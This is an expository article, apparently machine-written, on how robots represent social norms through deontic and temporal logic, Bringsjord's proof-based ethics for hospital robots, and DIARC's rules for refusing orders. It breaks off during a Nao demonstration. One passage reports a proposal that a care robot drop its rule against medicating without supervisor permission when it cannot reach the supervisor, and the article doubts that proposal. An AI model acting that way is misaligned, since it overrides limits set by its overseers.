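# How robot architectures represent social norms

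## What a social norm is and where it enters a robot

Social norms are rules of conduct that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow. Most are unwritten. For example, people lower their voices in a library and wait for someone to finish a phone call before speaking to them. Robots that fetch, guide or clean among people face the same expectations, so their designers have to decide how a robot should represent a rule such as "be quiet here". The rule might be a logical formula, a weighted entry in a network or an added penalty on a floor map. The choice limits which norms the robot can represent and affects whether anyone can find out afterwards why it broke one.

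### A working definition

Sociologists and economists have long treated norms as a force that acts on people from outside. A robot builder also needs to know how a norm is represented in the mind or program that follows it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Actions include omissions, mental acts and bringing about a result. The context includes the place, the time, the kind of event under way, and who is present in what role, including the agent's own role.

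The demand separates norms from habits and preferences. Many people take milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do, so Malle and colleagues class it as a widespread preference. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm. Behaviour alone does not always reveal the difference. On a hot day at the beach, a robot with a camera would see many people eating ice cream and many queuing for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. Goals also lack the demand, since an agent can pursue a goal that nobody expects of it. Values such as fairness or dignity apply across many situations, whereas a norm specifies an action and a setting.

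The definition does not require punishment, because a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce is still a norm. On this account, an agent complies with a norm only when it knows that the community follows and demands the instruction, and acts on it for that reason. A robot that is quiet in a library only because its loudspeaker is weak matches the expected behaviour but does not comply with the norm.

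### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Norms come in three deontic types. An obligation names something the agent must do, a prohibition something it must not do, and a permission something it may do. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, abbreviates them here as O, F (for "forbidden") and P. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. One operator is enough to define the other two. The usual scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from obligation, and with ¬ for "not" it comes to this:

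- F p = O ¬p. Shouting is forbidden if it is obligatory not to shout.
- P p = ¬O ¬p. Whispering is permissible if it is not obligatory to refrain from whispering.

One can equally start from permission and define p as obligatory if leaving p undone is not permissible. Logicians add axioms to these definitions, and several of those axioms are disputed.

"Permissible" in this sense is broader than the everyday "you may" because it includes obligatory acts. Returning a borrowed book, for example, is obligatory and therefore permissible, but it is not optional. An optional act is one the agent may do or leave undone, such as sitting by the window. Every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden as long as obligations never conflict, which a robot among people cannot assume.

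Agents sometimes violate obligations, so O p ("p is obligatory") does not imply that p is true, whereas "p is necessarily true" does. A program therefore has to store "the robot must be quiet" separately from "the robot is quiet", or it cannot detect a violation.

Most norms apply only under certain conditions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, writes O(p | q) for "p is obligatory if q is the case". He also separates norms that regulate behaviour from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, walking out of a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing. A robot needs both kinds, because it can't apply "Do not speak loudly" without a rule for what counts as loud, such as speech above 50 decibels in a reading room.

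### Statements about time

Deontic operators do not by themselves fix when things have to happen. For that, roboticists borrow temporal logic, which computer scientists developed for checking programs. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, describes a run of events as a sequence of steps, each with a list of the statements true at that step. Four operators then state conditions on the whole sequence:

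- G p ("globally"): p holds at every step. "The fire exit is always clear."
- F p ("in future"): p holds now or at some later step. "Sooner or later the bus comes."
- X p ("next"): p holds at the very next step. "After this song comes the news."
- p U q ("until"): p holds at every step until q does, and q does come about. "The chain stays on the door until the visitor shows a badge."

In this literature, the letter F means "forbidden" when used with the operators O and P, and "eventually" when used with G, X and U. Writing prohibitions as O ¬p avoids the ambiguity.

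*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) combines the operators in orders for a robot that patrols an office floor. G F kitchen requires the robot to keep returning to the kitchen. G(kitchen → X room) requires it to go to the meeting room straight after every kitchen visit, and G wifi requires it to stay within range of the router at all times. One of the paper's two example routes breaks the specification because the robot briefly leaves wifi range.

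Such formulas are exact, but it is easy to write the wrong one. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, discusses F(kitchen ∧ F fridge), where ∧ means "and". This formula requires a fridge visit no earlier than some kitchen visit, so it can be mistaken for "first the kitchen, then the fridge". However, it also allows a robot to go to the fridge, then to the kitchen and then back to the fridge. Ruling out the early fridge visit requires adding the condition (¬fridge) U kitchen.

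The operators also express the order of events but not the time between them, so F p is true whether p happens in a minute or in a year. Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous time, adds a time interval to the operator. If time is measured in minutes, F[0,10] p means "p within ten minutes."

A temporal formula only describes a sequence of events. G ¬loud ("it is never loud") is true of some afternoons and false of others, but it doesn't express that the community wants it to be true. That requirement has to come from elsewhere: a deontic operator in front of the formula, a penalty when the formula is false, or a planner built to make it true.

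### Three norms for a library robot

A small invented case makes it possible to compare notations. A robot works in a public library under three norms:

- **Quiet:** do not speak loudly here.
- **Warning:** warn people aloud of danger, even here.
- **Book:** bring a requested book within ten minutes.

The quiet norm, O(¬loud | library) in the notation above, tests how an architecture handles context, because it lapses when the robot leaves the library for the street. The formalism needs a way to represent the condition "library", and the robot needs a way to tell that it is in one.

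The warning norm, O(warn aloud | danger), is a test case for exceptions. Suppose a shelf is about to fall on a reader and only a loud voice will carry. Both norms apply, but the robot cannot follow both. Anyone would know that the warning takes priority over quiet, but the two formulas don't specify this. The designer has to add a ranking, a pair of weights or an explicit exception to the quiet norm.

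The norm for delivering a requested book sets a deadline. Plain temporal logic can express that every request leads to a delivery, G(requested → F delivered), but a robot that brings the book months later still satisfies this formula. G(requested → F[0,10] delivered) requires delivery within 10 time units of the request. The robot must then remember when each request came in, because the norm applies to each one separately.

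### The parts of a robot and the places where norms act

A robot architecture is how a robot's software is divided into parts and how information flows between them. According to *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (2025), researchers compare architectures by functions such as perception, attention, memory, reasoning and learning. Six parts are enough to trace a norm through the software: dialogue, the goal manager, perception, beliefs, the planner and the motion controller.

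Dialogue software turns speech into a logical expression. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) gives an example from DIARC, an architecture from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. Someone in a kitchen asks, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" The language components turn this request into the goal that the person should have something that cuts tomatoes. The goal manager, which tracks the robot's goals, expands this goal into a script for finding the object, picking it up and bringing it to the person.

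Perception and beliefs supply the facts the planner needs. In Quartey's running example, someone wants the red book on the table moved to the sofa. The cameras have to identify the right book, and the belief store has to record that it is on the table. The planner then puts together a sequence of actions, using the stored conditions and effects of each one. "Pick up" requires that the book is on the table, that the robot is near it and that its hand is empty. Afterwards the robot holds the book, and the planner deletes the entries for "on the table" and "hand empty". Finally, the motion controller turns "approach the sofa" into a collision-free path and motor commands.

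Planners commonly treat any fact missing from their stored knowledge as false. Quartey warns that this assumption suits perception poorly, because failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is none. Under the same assumption, if a designer forgets to include a prohibition, the planner evaluates "not forbidden" as true and treats the action as permissible.

Norms can enter at several of these parts. In the goal manager, an obligation can create a goal. The warning norm has to work this way because nobody asks the robot to warn them. Malle and colleagues propose that the strength of the community's demand should set the goal's priority. In their scheme, a permission confirms a goal the robot already has, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal once an action or consequence along the way turns out to be forbidden.

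Prohibitions can also rule out plans before the robot moves. Malle and colleagues point out that checking every possible course of action against every stored norm soon becomes too much for any computer. They suggest that the robot should consult only the norms of its present context, plan mainly from the obligations among them, and ask a person when a goal matches none of its obligations. A robot can also reject actions while it is moving. *EvoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots that travel among people, predicts where the next action leads, blocks it if the predicted course breaks a constraint, and substitutes the candidate action with the widest safety margin.

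Unlike a veto, a cost discourages an action without forbidding it. Suppose the direct path to the reader is 20 metres long but cuts between two people in conversation, while a detour around them is 26 metres. If interrupting the conversation adds a cost equal to 10 metres, the direct path scores 30 and the robot takes the detour. If it adds only 4, the direct path scores 24 and the robot goes between them. If the detour were blocked, the robot could still take the direct path, whereas a veto would leave it stuck. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the size of the cost.

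Norms also affect what the robot says and how loudly. The quiet norm applies to volume, while other norms apply to content, where the order of processing matters. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes how DIARC ties each phrase of a request to a particular object or person before passing the request to moral reasoning in the goal manager. If a phrase is ambiguous, the robot asks a clarifying question before that reasoning begins. A robot told to hide another reader's bag might therefore ask "Which bag?" before checking any norms, and the question would make it sound willing to comply.

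### Explicit norms and trained policies

All of this assumes that the robot stores its norms as data, separate from the programs that use them. People can then inspect the norms. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, write norms in a policy language. A human controller can switch the agent from a norm-abiding mode to a riskier one, for instance in an urgent rescue. Policy makers can simulate the agent's plans in each mode and rewrite a policy that has unwanted results.

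An agent can also use its stored norms to explain its decisions. In Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues' *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), the agent represents its rules in a temporal logic. A user can ask which rules it has and how far it violated them. To answer a "why" question, the program compares how well the agent's actions and the alternatives open to it follow the rules.

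Many recent robots have no such store. They run on a trained policy, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements, and any influence norms have on their behaviour is encoded somewhere in the network's weights. Malle and colleagues had objected that agents trained with earlier learning methods "cannot express what they have learned", only that an action is the best one in the situation. That action might reflect a norm, a habit or convenience. Such an agent also cannot recognise a conflict between norms, because it has no explicit norms to compare.

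An experiment from October 2026 illustrates the objection. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot stays still when nobody has asked it for anything. Six trained policies were run in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, each starting from the same 200 arrangements of objects. With an empty instruction, all six moved the arm in every episode, and five completed some task in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes. Adding the rule "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six.

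The training data explain much of this. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with the finished task, and some laboratories also delete the moments in which the robot stands still, so the policies had never seen an example of holding back. Any learner that watches behaviour has this problem with prohibitions, because people who obey one usually leave nothing to observe. Jang and colleagues retrained one policy three separate times to hold still on inputs that specify no task. All three versions stopped touching things, but only one reliably kept its arm in place, and the training did not generalize to instructions that the robot could not carry out. A check outside the network worked better. It compared the planned movement with the one for an empty instruction and stopped the robot if the two were nearly the same. This held the arm still on non-task inputs for five of the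 six policies.

These tests used simulated arms rather than robots among people, and only one wording of the rule. But "do not move unless asked" is a very simple prohibition. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) likewise reports that safety constraints in plain language can have little effect on a policy's actions, and investigates a separate filter to enforce them. Stating a rule to a policy in words is evidently not enough to give it a norm.

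Explicit norms also have drawbacks. Somebody usually has to write them, and Alcaraz observes that reasoning with them often works poorly in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear, which is where trained policies do well. Quartey stresses that a plan can perfectly satisfy a specification that misstates what the person meant. But explicit norms can also be learned from data. *EvoPlan* extracts the unstated norms of movement from unlabelled logs of past robot journeys and expresses them as a single formula of signal temporal logic, which the robot's software checks before each move.

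## Deontic logic for hospital robots

A robot that stores its norms as formulas can check an action against them by searching for a proof. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that people choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic, and that the robot perform only actions it can prove permissible under that code. ("Logicist" refers to AI built on formal logic.) The proposal is neutral between ethical theories, so a hospital could adopt a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

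### Two robots in an intensive care unit

The 2006 paper sets its example in 2020. Robot R1 cares for a patient on life support who is slowly regaining her strength. Robot R2 cares for a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end the life support without authorisation so that the patient's organs go to five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

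Bringsjord and colleagues write down four candidate codes and ask whether each one guarantees the best outcome, in which the life support stays on and the drug arrives.

| Code | Rule for R1 | Rule for R2 | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, R1 only | end the life support | none | no |
| Benevolent, R2 only | none | do not delay the drug | no |
| Harsh, both robots | end the life support | delay the drug | no |
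| Benevolent, both robots | do not end the life support | do not delay the drug | yes |

The codes use a logic by the philosopher John Horty, with one operator for "agent a sees to it that p" and another for "agent a ought to see to it that p". The second can be written O(a, p), so the last code in the table contains O(R1, ¬term), where "term" stands for ending the life support. Naming the agent makes a difference, as Horty's gambling example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A man with five dollars can keep them or bet them for a chance to win five more. In all the best outcomes he gambles and wins, so if "ought" means "true in the best outcomes", it ought to be that he gambles. But it doesn't follow that he ought to gamble, since he may well lose.

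The theorem prover takes each code as a premise and searches for a proof of the best outcome. Under the benevolent code for both robots, it derives the two duties. It can then derive the matching actions from an extra assumption that the robots always meet their "stringent" obligations, meaning those that they are obligated to have. The two actions together imply the best outcome. The benevolent code for R2 alone does not imply it, because R1 remains free to end the life support.

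Arkoudas and Bringsjord had implemented the logic and demonstrated the example in software, without a physical robot. Anyone can repeat the demonstration with an ordinary first-order theorem prover by encoding the operators as functions, so that O(R1, ¬term) becomes o(r1, n(term)). The proof shows only that the right code leads to the right result if the robots obey it.

It also establishes this only for the code as written in symbols. In the paper's May 2006 draft, the English explanation of the harsh code for both robots assigns delaying the drug to R1, while the formula assigns it to R2. A theorem prover works from the formula and cannot detect such an error. The method therefore keeps people involved. If the prover reaches no conclusion, the robot suspends its action and human overseers decide, using an interactive proof tool. Bringsjord and colleagues insist on proofs in natural deduction,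 a style close to the way mathematicians argue, so that the overseers can follow them.

### Standard deontic logic

Most discussions of obligation start from a simpler system without agents, standard deontic logic. It adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- **K (distribution):** O(p → q) → (O p → O q). Suppose it ought to be that R2 records the dose if it gives the drug. If R2 also ought to give the drug, then it ought to record the dose.
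- **D (no conflicts):** O p → ¬O ¬p. If R2 ought to give the drug, it is not the case that R2 ought to refrain from giving it.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem too. This applies only to what the logic itself proves. Nobody may infer "R2 ought to be late" from "R2 is late".

Logicians interpret the system with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds are acceptable, or ideal, relative to the actual one. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true if p holds in at least one. K is valid because q holds in any world where p and p → q both hold. D is valid because logicians assume that at least one acceptable world exists, and p and ¬p cannot both hold in the same world. Necessitation holds because theorems are true in every world.

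An obligation therefore extends to everything it logically implies. If a letter ought to be in the post, the system derives that it ought to be in the post or in the fire. Alf Ross published this puzzle in 1941. The same kind of inference causes real problems in the two cases below.

### Duties after a broken duty

Robots and people break norms, and other norms specify what to do then. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic handles these "contrary-to-duty" obligations badly. His puzzle needs only four sentences, here about R2:

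1. R2 ought to bring the drug.
2. It ought to be that if R2 brings the drug, it tells the patient that it is coming.
3. If R2 does not bring the drug, it ought not to tell the patient that it is coming.
4. R2 does not bring the drug.

The sentences describe an ordinary failure. They are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With b for "R2 brings the drug" and t for "R2 tells the patient", there are three obvious ways to write them down:

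| Sentence | Following the English | O outside both conditionals | O inside both conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O b | O b | O b |
| 2 | O(b → t) | O(b → t) | b → O t |
| 3 | ¬b → O ¬t | O(¬b → ¬t) | ¬b → O ¬t |
| 4 | ¬b | ¬b | ¬b |
| Result | contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

In the formalization that follows the English wording, sentences 1 and 2 imply O t by axiom K, and sentences 3 and 4 imply O ¬t by modus ponens. O t and O ¬t cannot both hold under axiom D.

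Putting O in front of both conditionals avoids the contradiction but makes sentence 3 redundant. In every world where R2 brings the drug, "if R2 does not bring it, then ..." is true whatever comes next. O b therefore implies both O(¬b → ¬t) and the opposite instruction, O(¬b → t). Moving O inside both conditionals makes sentence 2 redundant in the same way, because "if R2 brings it, then ..." is automatically true once R2 has failed to bring the drug.

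*Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) recommends p → O q for conditional norms in general, because O(p → q) easily makes a set of norms inconsistent. The table shows that p → O q still fails to preserve sentence 2.

Contrary-to-duty rules are common outside philosophy. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) cites one in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Bringsjord and colleagues present a version of the contrary-to-duty puzzle about a surgeon and concede that it threatens their method. They require robots to take only permissible actions and to perform the obligatory ones, but this does not settle what a robot should do after somebody else has done wrong.

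### From one conflict to every obligation

A second failure arises when two norms conflict, even if neither has been broken. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle (2014) imagine a robot that looks after a bedridden person at home. The person wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot ought to minimize the person's pain, but it ought not to give medication without a remote supervisor's permission. It can't reach the supervisor because the connection is down, and it knows that the drug would do no harm. If g means "the robot gives the drug", the norms and the facts together imply both O g and O ¬g.

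D makes this a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Deleting D does not help. Let s be any statement at all, for example "the robot sets fire to the kitchen":

1. O g, because the person is in pain.
2. O ¬g, because the robot has no permission.
3. ¬g → (g → s) is a theorem of propositional logic: if g is false, then "if g, then s" is true.
4. O(¬g → (g → s)), from line 3 by necessitation.
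5. O ¬g → O(g → s), from line 4 by K.
6. O(g → s), from lines 2 and 5.
7. O g → O s, from line 6 by K.
8. O s, from lines 1 and 7.

If the robot ought to bring about both g and ¬g, it follows that it ought to set fire to the kitchen (s). Putting ¬s in place of s shows that it also ought not to. Logicians call this deontic or normative explosion. No acceptable world contains both g and ¬g, so there are no acceptable worlds, and every statement is trivially true in all of them. This fault is especially serious for a robot that waits for a proof before acting, because the prover can now supply a proof for any action.

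Most practical conflicts are less direct. A robot may have to be in two rooms at once, which is physically impossible but not logically contradictory, so standard deontic logic can hold both obligations. They lead to a contradiction again once a designer adds the principle that "ought" implies "can". Scheutz and Malle derive it by reasoning that if A and B are both obligatory, then doing both is obligatory and must therefore be possible, but it isn't.

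They also suggest that the care robot could use this principle to resolve the conflict. Since it cannot reach the supervisor, it cannot be obligated to get permission. It could then drop the rule against acting without permission, give the drug and explain itself later. Dropping the rule is doubtful, because being unable to get permission does not show that the robot may act without it. Many safety rules exist specifically for times when no supervisor is around.

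### Repairs

Some repairs replace the "if" with the conditional obligation O(q | p), which logicians call dyadic because it takes two arguments. In Bengt Hansson's 1969 reading, the logic ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in the best worlds where p holds. Sentences 2 and 3 become O(t | b) and O(¬t | ¬b). The best worlds overall are those where R2 brings the drug and announces it. Among the worse worlds where it stays away, the best are those where it keeps silent. The four sentences are now consistent and independent.

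The difficulty is now in getting from a conditional obligation to a plain one. Two rules for this step are appealing. Factual detachment lets one infer O ¬t from ¬b and O(¬t | ¬b), and deontic detachment lets one infer O t from O b and O(t | b). Accepting both brings the contradiction back.

Without factual detachment, a robot that has failed to bring the drug cannot derive what it should do now. Without deontic detachment, the logic has trouble with James Forrester's example, in which a man ought to kill his mother gently if he is going to kill her. Factual detachment then derives a duty to kill her gently from the fact that he is going to kill her. A common compromise applies factual detachment only when nobody can change the condition any more, which requires the robot to know which facts are settled.

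José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish ideal from actual obligations. R2 ideally ought to bring the drug and announce it, but given what it has decided, it actually ought to keep silent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which one should guide action. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported a conflict between some of the logic's semantic conditions in 2017, and Carmo and Jones published a revised version in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) continues this research.

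Another option is to weaken the axioms. Dropping D would not block the derivation of O s, which never used it, so something more basic has to change. Some logics no longer combine O p and O q into O(p ∧ q), and others restrict the rule that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. Paraconsistent logics keep the modal rules but stop a contradiction from implying everything. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) shows that explosion returns even in these logics if prohibition is defined with a classical negation.

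All three kinds of logic block good inferences along with the bad one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. He also ought to visit Tom, and to hand over a letter if he does. None of the three logics can derive that he ought to hand over the letter, although the letter has nothing to do with Jones. Newer "adaptive" logics are designed to suspend a rule only for the obligations that conflict.

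People mostly resolve conflicts between norms by ranking them. A parent whose child is choking misses a lunch appointment because helping the child is the stronger duty. A robot can likewise keep both norms and act on the stronger one, but somebody has to supply the ranking, and it doesn't resolve conflicts between norms of equal rank. The robot must also be able to withdraw a conclusion when a stronger norm comes into play. Logics with defeasible rules allow this, unlike ordinary proofs. For example, *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints that other rules can pre-empt, which removes Chisholm's contradiction.

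### Agents, times and beliefs

Bringsjord's group later used a richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) build it on the event calculus, a first-order logic theory of how events change the world. They add operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires and intends at a given time. The obligation operator now takes four arguments, and O(a, t, σ, φ) means that agent a, at time t and in situation σ, ought to make φ true.

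The time index separates duties that standard deontic logic does not distinguish. R2 can have a duty at eight o'clock to bring the drug and a duty at nine to apologise for not having brought it. The index does not help with rules about standing conditions, such as "no dogs on the ward, but any dog on the ward must be on a lead", where both norms apply at the same moment.

Beliefs need their own operators because ordinary logic lets a prover replace a name with any other name for the same thing. Suppose a robot knows that the patient in bed four must not have penicillin, but does not know that this patient is Mrs Jones. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, the prover could substitute "Mrs Jones" for "the patient in bed four" and conclude that the robot knows Mrs Jones must not have penicillin. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive a contradiction from a case of this form. The calculus blocks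 the substitution, so it can represent a robot that breaks a norm out of ignorance.

The calculus also connects norms to action. If an agent knows that it is in a situation, believes that it has an obligation there and does have that obligation, the calculus derives that the agent intends to fulfil it. A program called ShadowProver does the reasoning. It temporarily replaces each statement about belief or obligation with an opaque symbol, runs a fast first-order prover on the result, applies the special rules for the operators, and repeats.

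The 2017 tests concern the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful acts if the benefit is large enough and the harm is only a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord programmed two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a track where it kills one person instead. In the other, the agent can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. The program allowed the agent to switch the trolley but not to push someone, because the pushed person's death would be the means of saving the others. The two cases required 39 and 38 formulas, and simulating them with the agent's action took 1.1 and 0.8 seconds, respectively.

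These are small problems, and the programmers hand-coded the obligation to save the two people. Neither case tests how the calculus handles conflicting obligations, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their operator blocks the standard contradictions. The calculus also could not represent uncertainty. Its first-order core is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. Two years later, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) still described automating its proofs as a problem that needs new methods.

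The 2017 work also relaxes the original requirement to prove that an action is permissible. It treats an action as "not forbidden" if there is no proof that it is forbidden, so forgotten prohibitions are a problem again.

### What a proof guarantees

Bringsjord and colleagues accept these difficulties mainly because they want robots that people can trust. Engineers usually test software on many cases and trust it if it does well. But a robot can pass every trial and fail in the next situation, whereas a proof covers every situation that fits its premises. The researchers allow that another approach could work, but they know of none that offers the same assurance. They also expect the computation to be manageable, since the ethical code and background knowledge for one setting should need no more than four million formulas.

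Scheutz and Malle, by contrast, regard human obligations as a partly inconsistent network, with differing priorities and strengths, that individuals can do little to change. People manage by reasoning about which obligations to keep and justifying to others why they break the rest. If they are right, a faithful formalization of human norms would contain inconsistencies from which standard deontic logic can prove anything, so the guarantee would be worthless.

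A designer can look for such conflicts in advance. Furbach and Schon translate deontic logic into a form that Hyper, an existing theorem prover, can process, and use Hyper to check whether a set of norms is consistent. The care robot's two norms are consistent by themselves and conflict only when the person is in pain and the line is down. A useful check therefore has to cover the possible facts as well as the norms, and twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations.

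The logicist method therefore looks most convincing where norms are few, written down and already ranked, as in some hospital protocols. Bringsjord and colleagues accept part of this limit. They acknowledge that their approach cannot help where people cannot formulate a code, and they advise against using robots in life-or-death situations of that kind.

### The library norms

In standard deontic logic, the three norms of the library robot come out like this:

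- **Quiet:** library → O ¬loud
- **Warning:** danger → O warn
- **Book:** requested → O delivered

In the falling shelf case, the first two norms give O ¬loud and O warn. Warning people requires being loud, so O warn implies O loud. This contradicts O ¬loud and leads to explosion, so the robot can prove that it ought to do anything, including pushing the shelf.

The simplest repair is to write the exception into the quiet norm: (library ∧ ¬danger) → O ¬loud. When the shelf topples, only the warning norm applies, and the robot can use D to derive the permission it needs from O warn. On a normal day, however, the robot can derive its duty to be quiet only if it can prove that there is no danger. Each further exception adds another condition that it must prove.

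The dyadic version has two norms, O(¬loud | library) and O(warn | library ∧ danger). They are consistent because the best library worlds are quiet and free of danger, while the best library worlds with a danger, such as a falling shelf, contain a shouted warning. The robot must then derive its duty from the full description of its situation. If it also derives the duty to be quiet from "library" alone, the conflict returns.

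The book norm has no deadline in this notation, but the event calculus can add one. If the request comes at time t, the robot ought to make it true that a delivery happens at some time u, with t ≤ u ≤ t + 10. If ten minutes pass without a delivery, the robot has violated that duty. A separate contrary-to-duty norm is needed to specify what the robot then owes the person who asked, perhaps an apology and a new estimate.

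## Obligation and permission in the DIARC architecture

Bringsjord's hospital robots have to prove that an action is permissible before they take it. In DIARC, the architecture from Scheutz's laboratory, a robot that is given an order has to decide whether to accept it and, if not, what reason to give. According to Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz began implementing normative reasoning for robots in 2014. A set of rules for refusing orders followed in 2015. The rules use the terms "obligatory" and "permitted" but omit the axioms that cause problems in standard deontic logic.

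### From a spoken order to an action

DIARC is a template that designers fill with different components for different robots, as Scheutz, Williams and colleagues explain in their 2019 chapter *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*. The components run in parallel, each at its own pace, and each stores knowledge in whatever form suits it, but the messages between them are always logical expressions. A norm written as a logical expression can therefore refer both to what the camera detects and to what a person has just said.

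A spoken order passes through these steps:

1. The speech recogniser turns sound into text.
2. The parser looks up each word in a dictionary, which gives its grammatical role and a fragment of logical meaning, and combines the fragments into one expression.
3. The pragmatics component works out what the speaker intends, so that "Could you deliver the package?" counts as a request.
4. Reference resolution ties phrases such as "the package" to particular objects.
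5. The dialogue manager checks the request against the belief component, which stores facts and draws inferences from them.
6. The goal manager looks for an action script that achieves the goal.

An action script is a small program made of other scripts, conditions, loops and primitive actions. Components advertise the primitive actions they can perform. A vision component might offer "find object" and an arm component "grasp object". Each action has conditions that must hold before, during and after it.

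Before the goal manager starts an action, it checks that the action is not forbidden and will not put the robot into a forbidden state. Then it checks the preconditions, using the robot's sensors if possible. If a condition fails, the goal manager cancels the action and reports which one failed. The robot can use that report to explain itself.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

Until the mid-2010s, robots that could refuse an order at all mostly did so because they were unable to carry it out. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, wanted one mechanism for every kind of reason. They list five conditions that an order has to meet:

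1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it.
2. **Capacity:** the robot is physically able to do it.
3. **Goal priority and timing:** the robot can do it now.
4. **Social role and obligation:** the robot's role obliges it to do it.
5. **Normative permissibility:** doing it violates no norm.

The dialogue component tests an order in a fixed sequence. It first queries the goal manager for a script that achieves the goal. If there is none, the robot says it does not know how. Next it checks with the belief component whether the robot should adopt the goal, which covers the fourth and fifth conditions. If so, it checks whether the goal has failed in execution. If the order passes every test, the robot replies "okay".

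A DIARC robot gives the first check that fails as its reason for refusing. If someone orders it to do something that is wrong and that it also doesn't know how to do, it says it doesn't know how and never checks the norm. A later experiment suggests that this order should be reversed. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people which refusal they preferred when a command broke a norm and also strained the robot's abilities. The nine commands told a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push, drop or throw a cup at a person named Gabbie. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. The results favoured consistently giving the normative reason, and in some cases adding the robot's physical limits. The experiment measured people's preferences and did not test DIARC itself.

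### The rules for obligation and safety

With a for the robot, b for the person giving the order and φ for the result that the person wants, the 2015 rules come to this, slightly simplified:

- **Goal:** obl(a, φ) ∧ ¬per(a, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(a, φ). The robot adopts a goal if it is obligatory and the robot has no permission to leave it undone.
- **Supervisor:** want(b, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(b, a) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(a, φ). A superior's wishes are obligatory unless they are reserved for administrators.
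- **Administrator:** want(b, φ) ∧ role(b, adminOf(a)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(a, φ). An administrator can also order the reserved things.
- **Unsafe goals:** unsafe(φ) ⇒ per(a, ¬φ). Any agent may leave an unsafe goal undone.
- **Harm:** a goal is unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot.
- **Edge:** if there is no support ahead, moving forward one metre could harm the robot, unless there is an exception to this rule.

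The expressions obl and per are ordinary predicates, like "red" or "holding", although they resemble the operators O and P. Only the listed rules connect them. In standard deontic logic, P ¬φ means the same as ¬O φ, so ¬P ¬φ means O φ. If obl and per worked this way, the second half of the goal rule's condition would repeat the first. It would also be a contradiction for an order to be obligatory when the robot may leave it undone, which is the case Briggs and Scheutz wrote the second half to handle.

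In DIARC, obl(a, φ) means roughly that someone with the right authority wants φ, and per(a, ¬φ) means that the robot has an excuse not to do φ. A robot can have both without deriving arbitrary obligations from them. However, it also can't draw the inferences that the deontic axioms would license. An excuse always overrides an obligation, and the robot has no way to weigh one obligation against another.

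The rule for unsafe goals lets the robot refuse an unsafe act but does not forbid the act. These rules keep the robot from adopting an unsafe goal only when the goal comes from an order. If the goal came from another rule, the robot would have to rely on the goal manager's separate check for forbidden actions. The harm rule also does not distinguish between a scratch and a death. A robot ordered to hold up a falling shelf would refuse if the shelf might damage its arm, even if a person were underneath.

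### A Nao at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rules on a Nao robot standing on a table. A person told the robot to sit down and stand up, and it did. The person then told it to walk forward, towards the edge.

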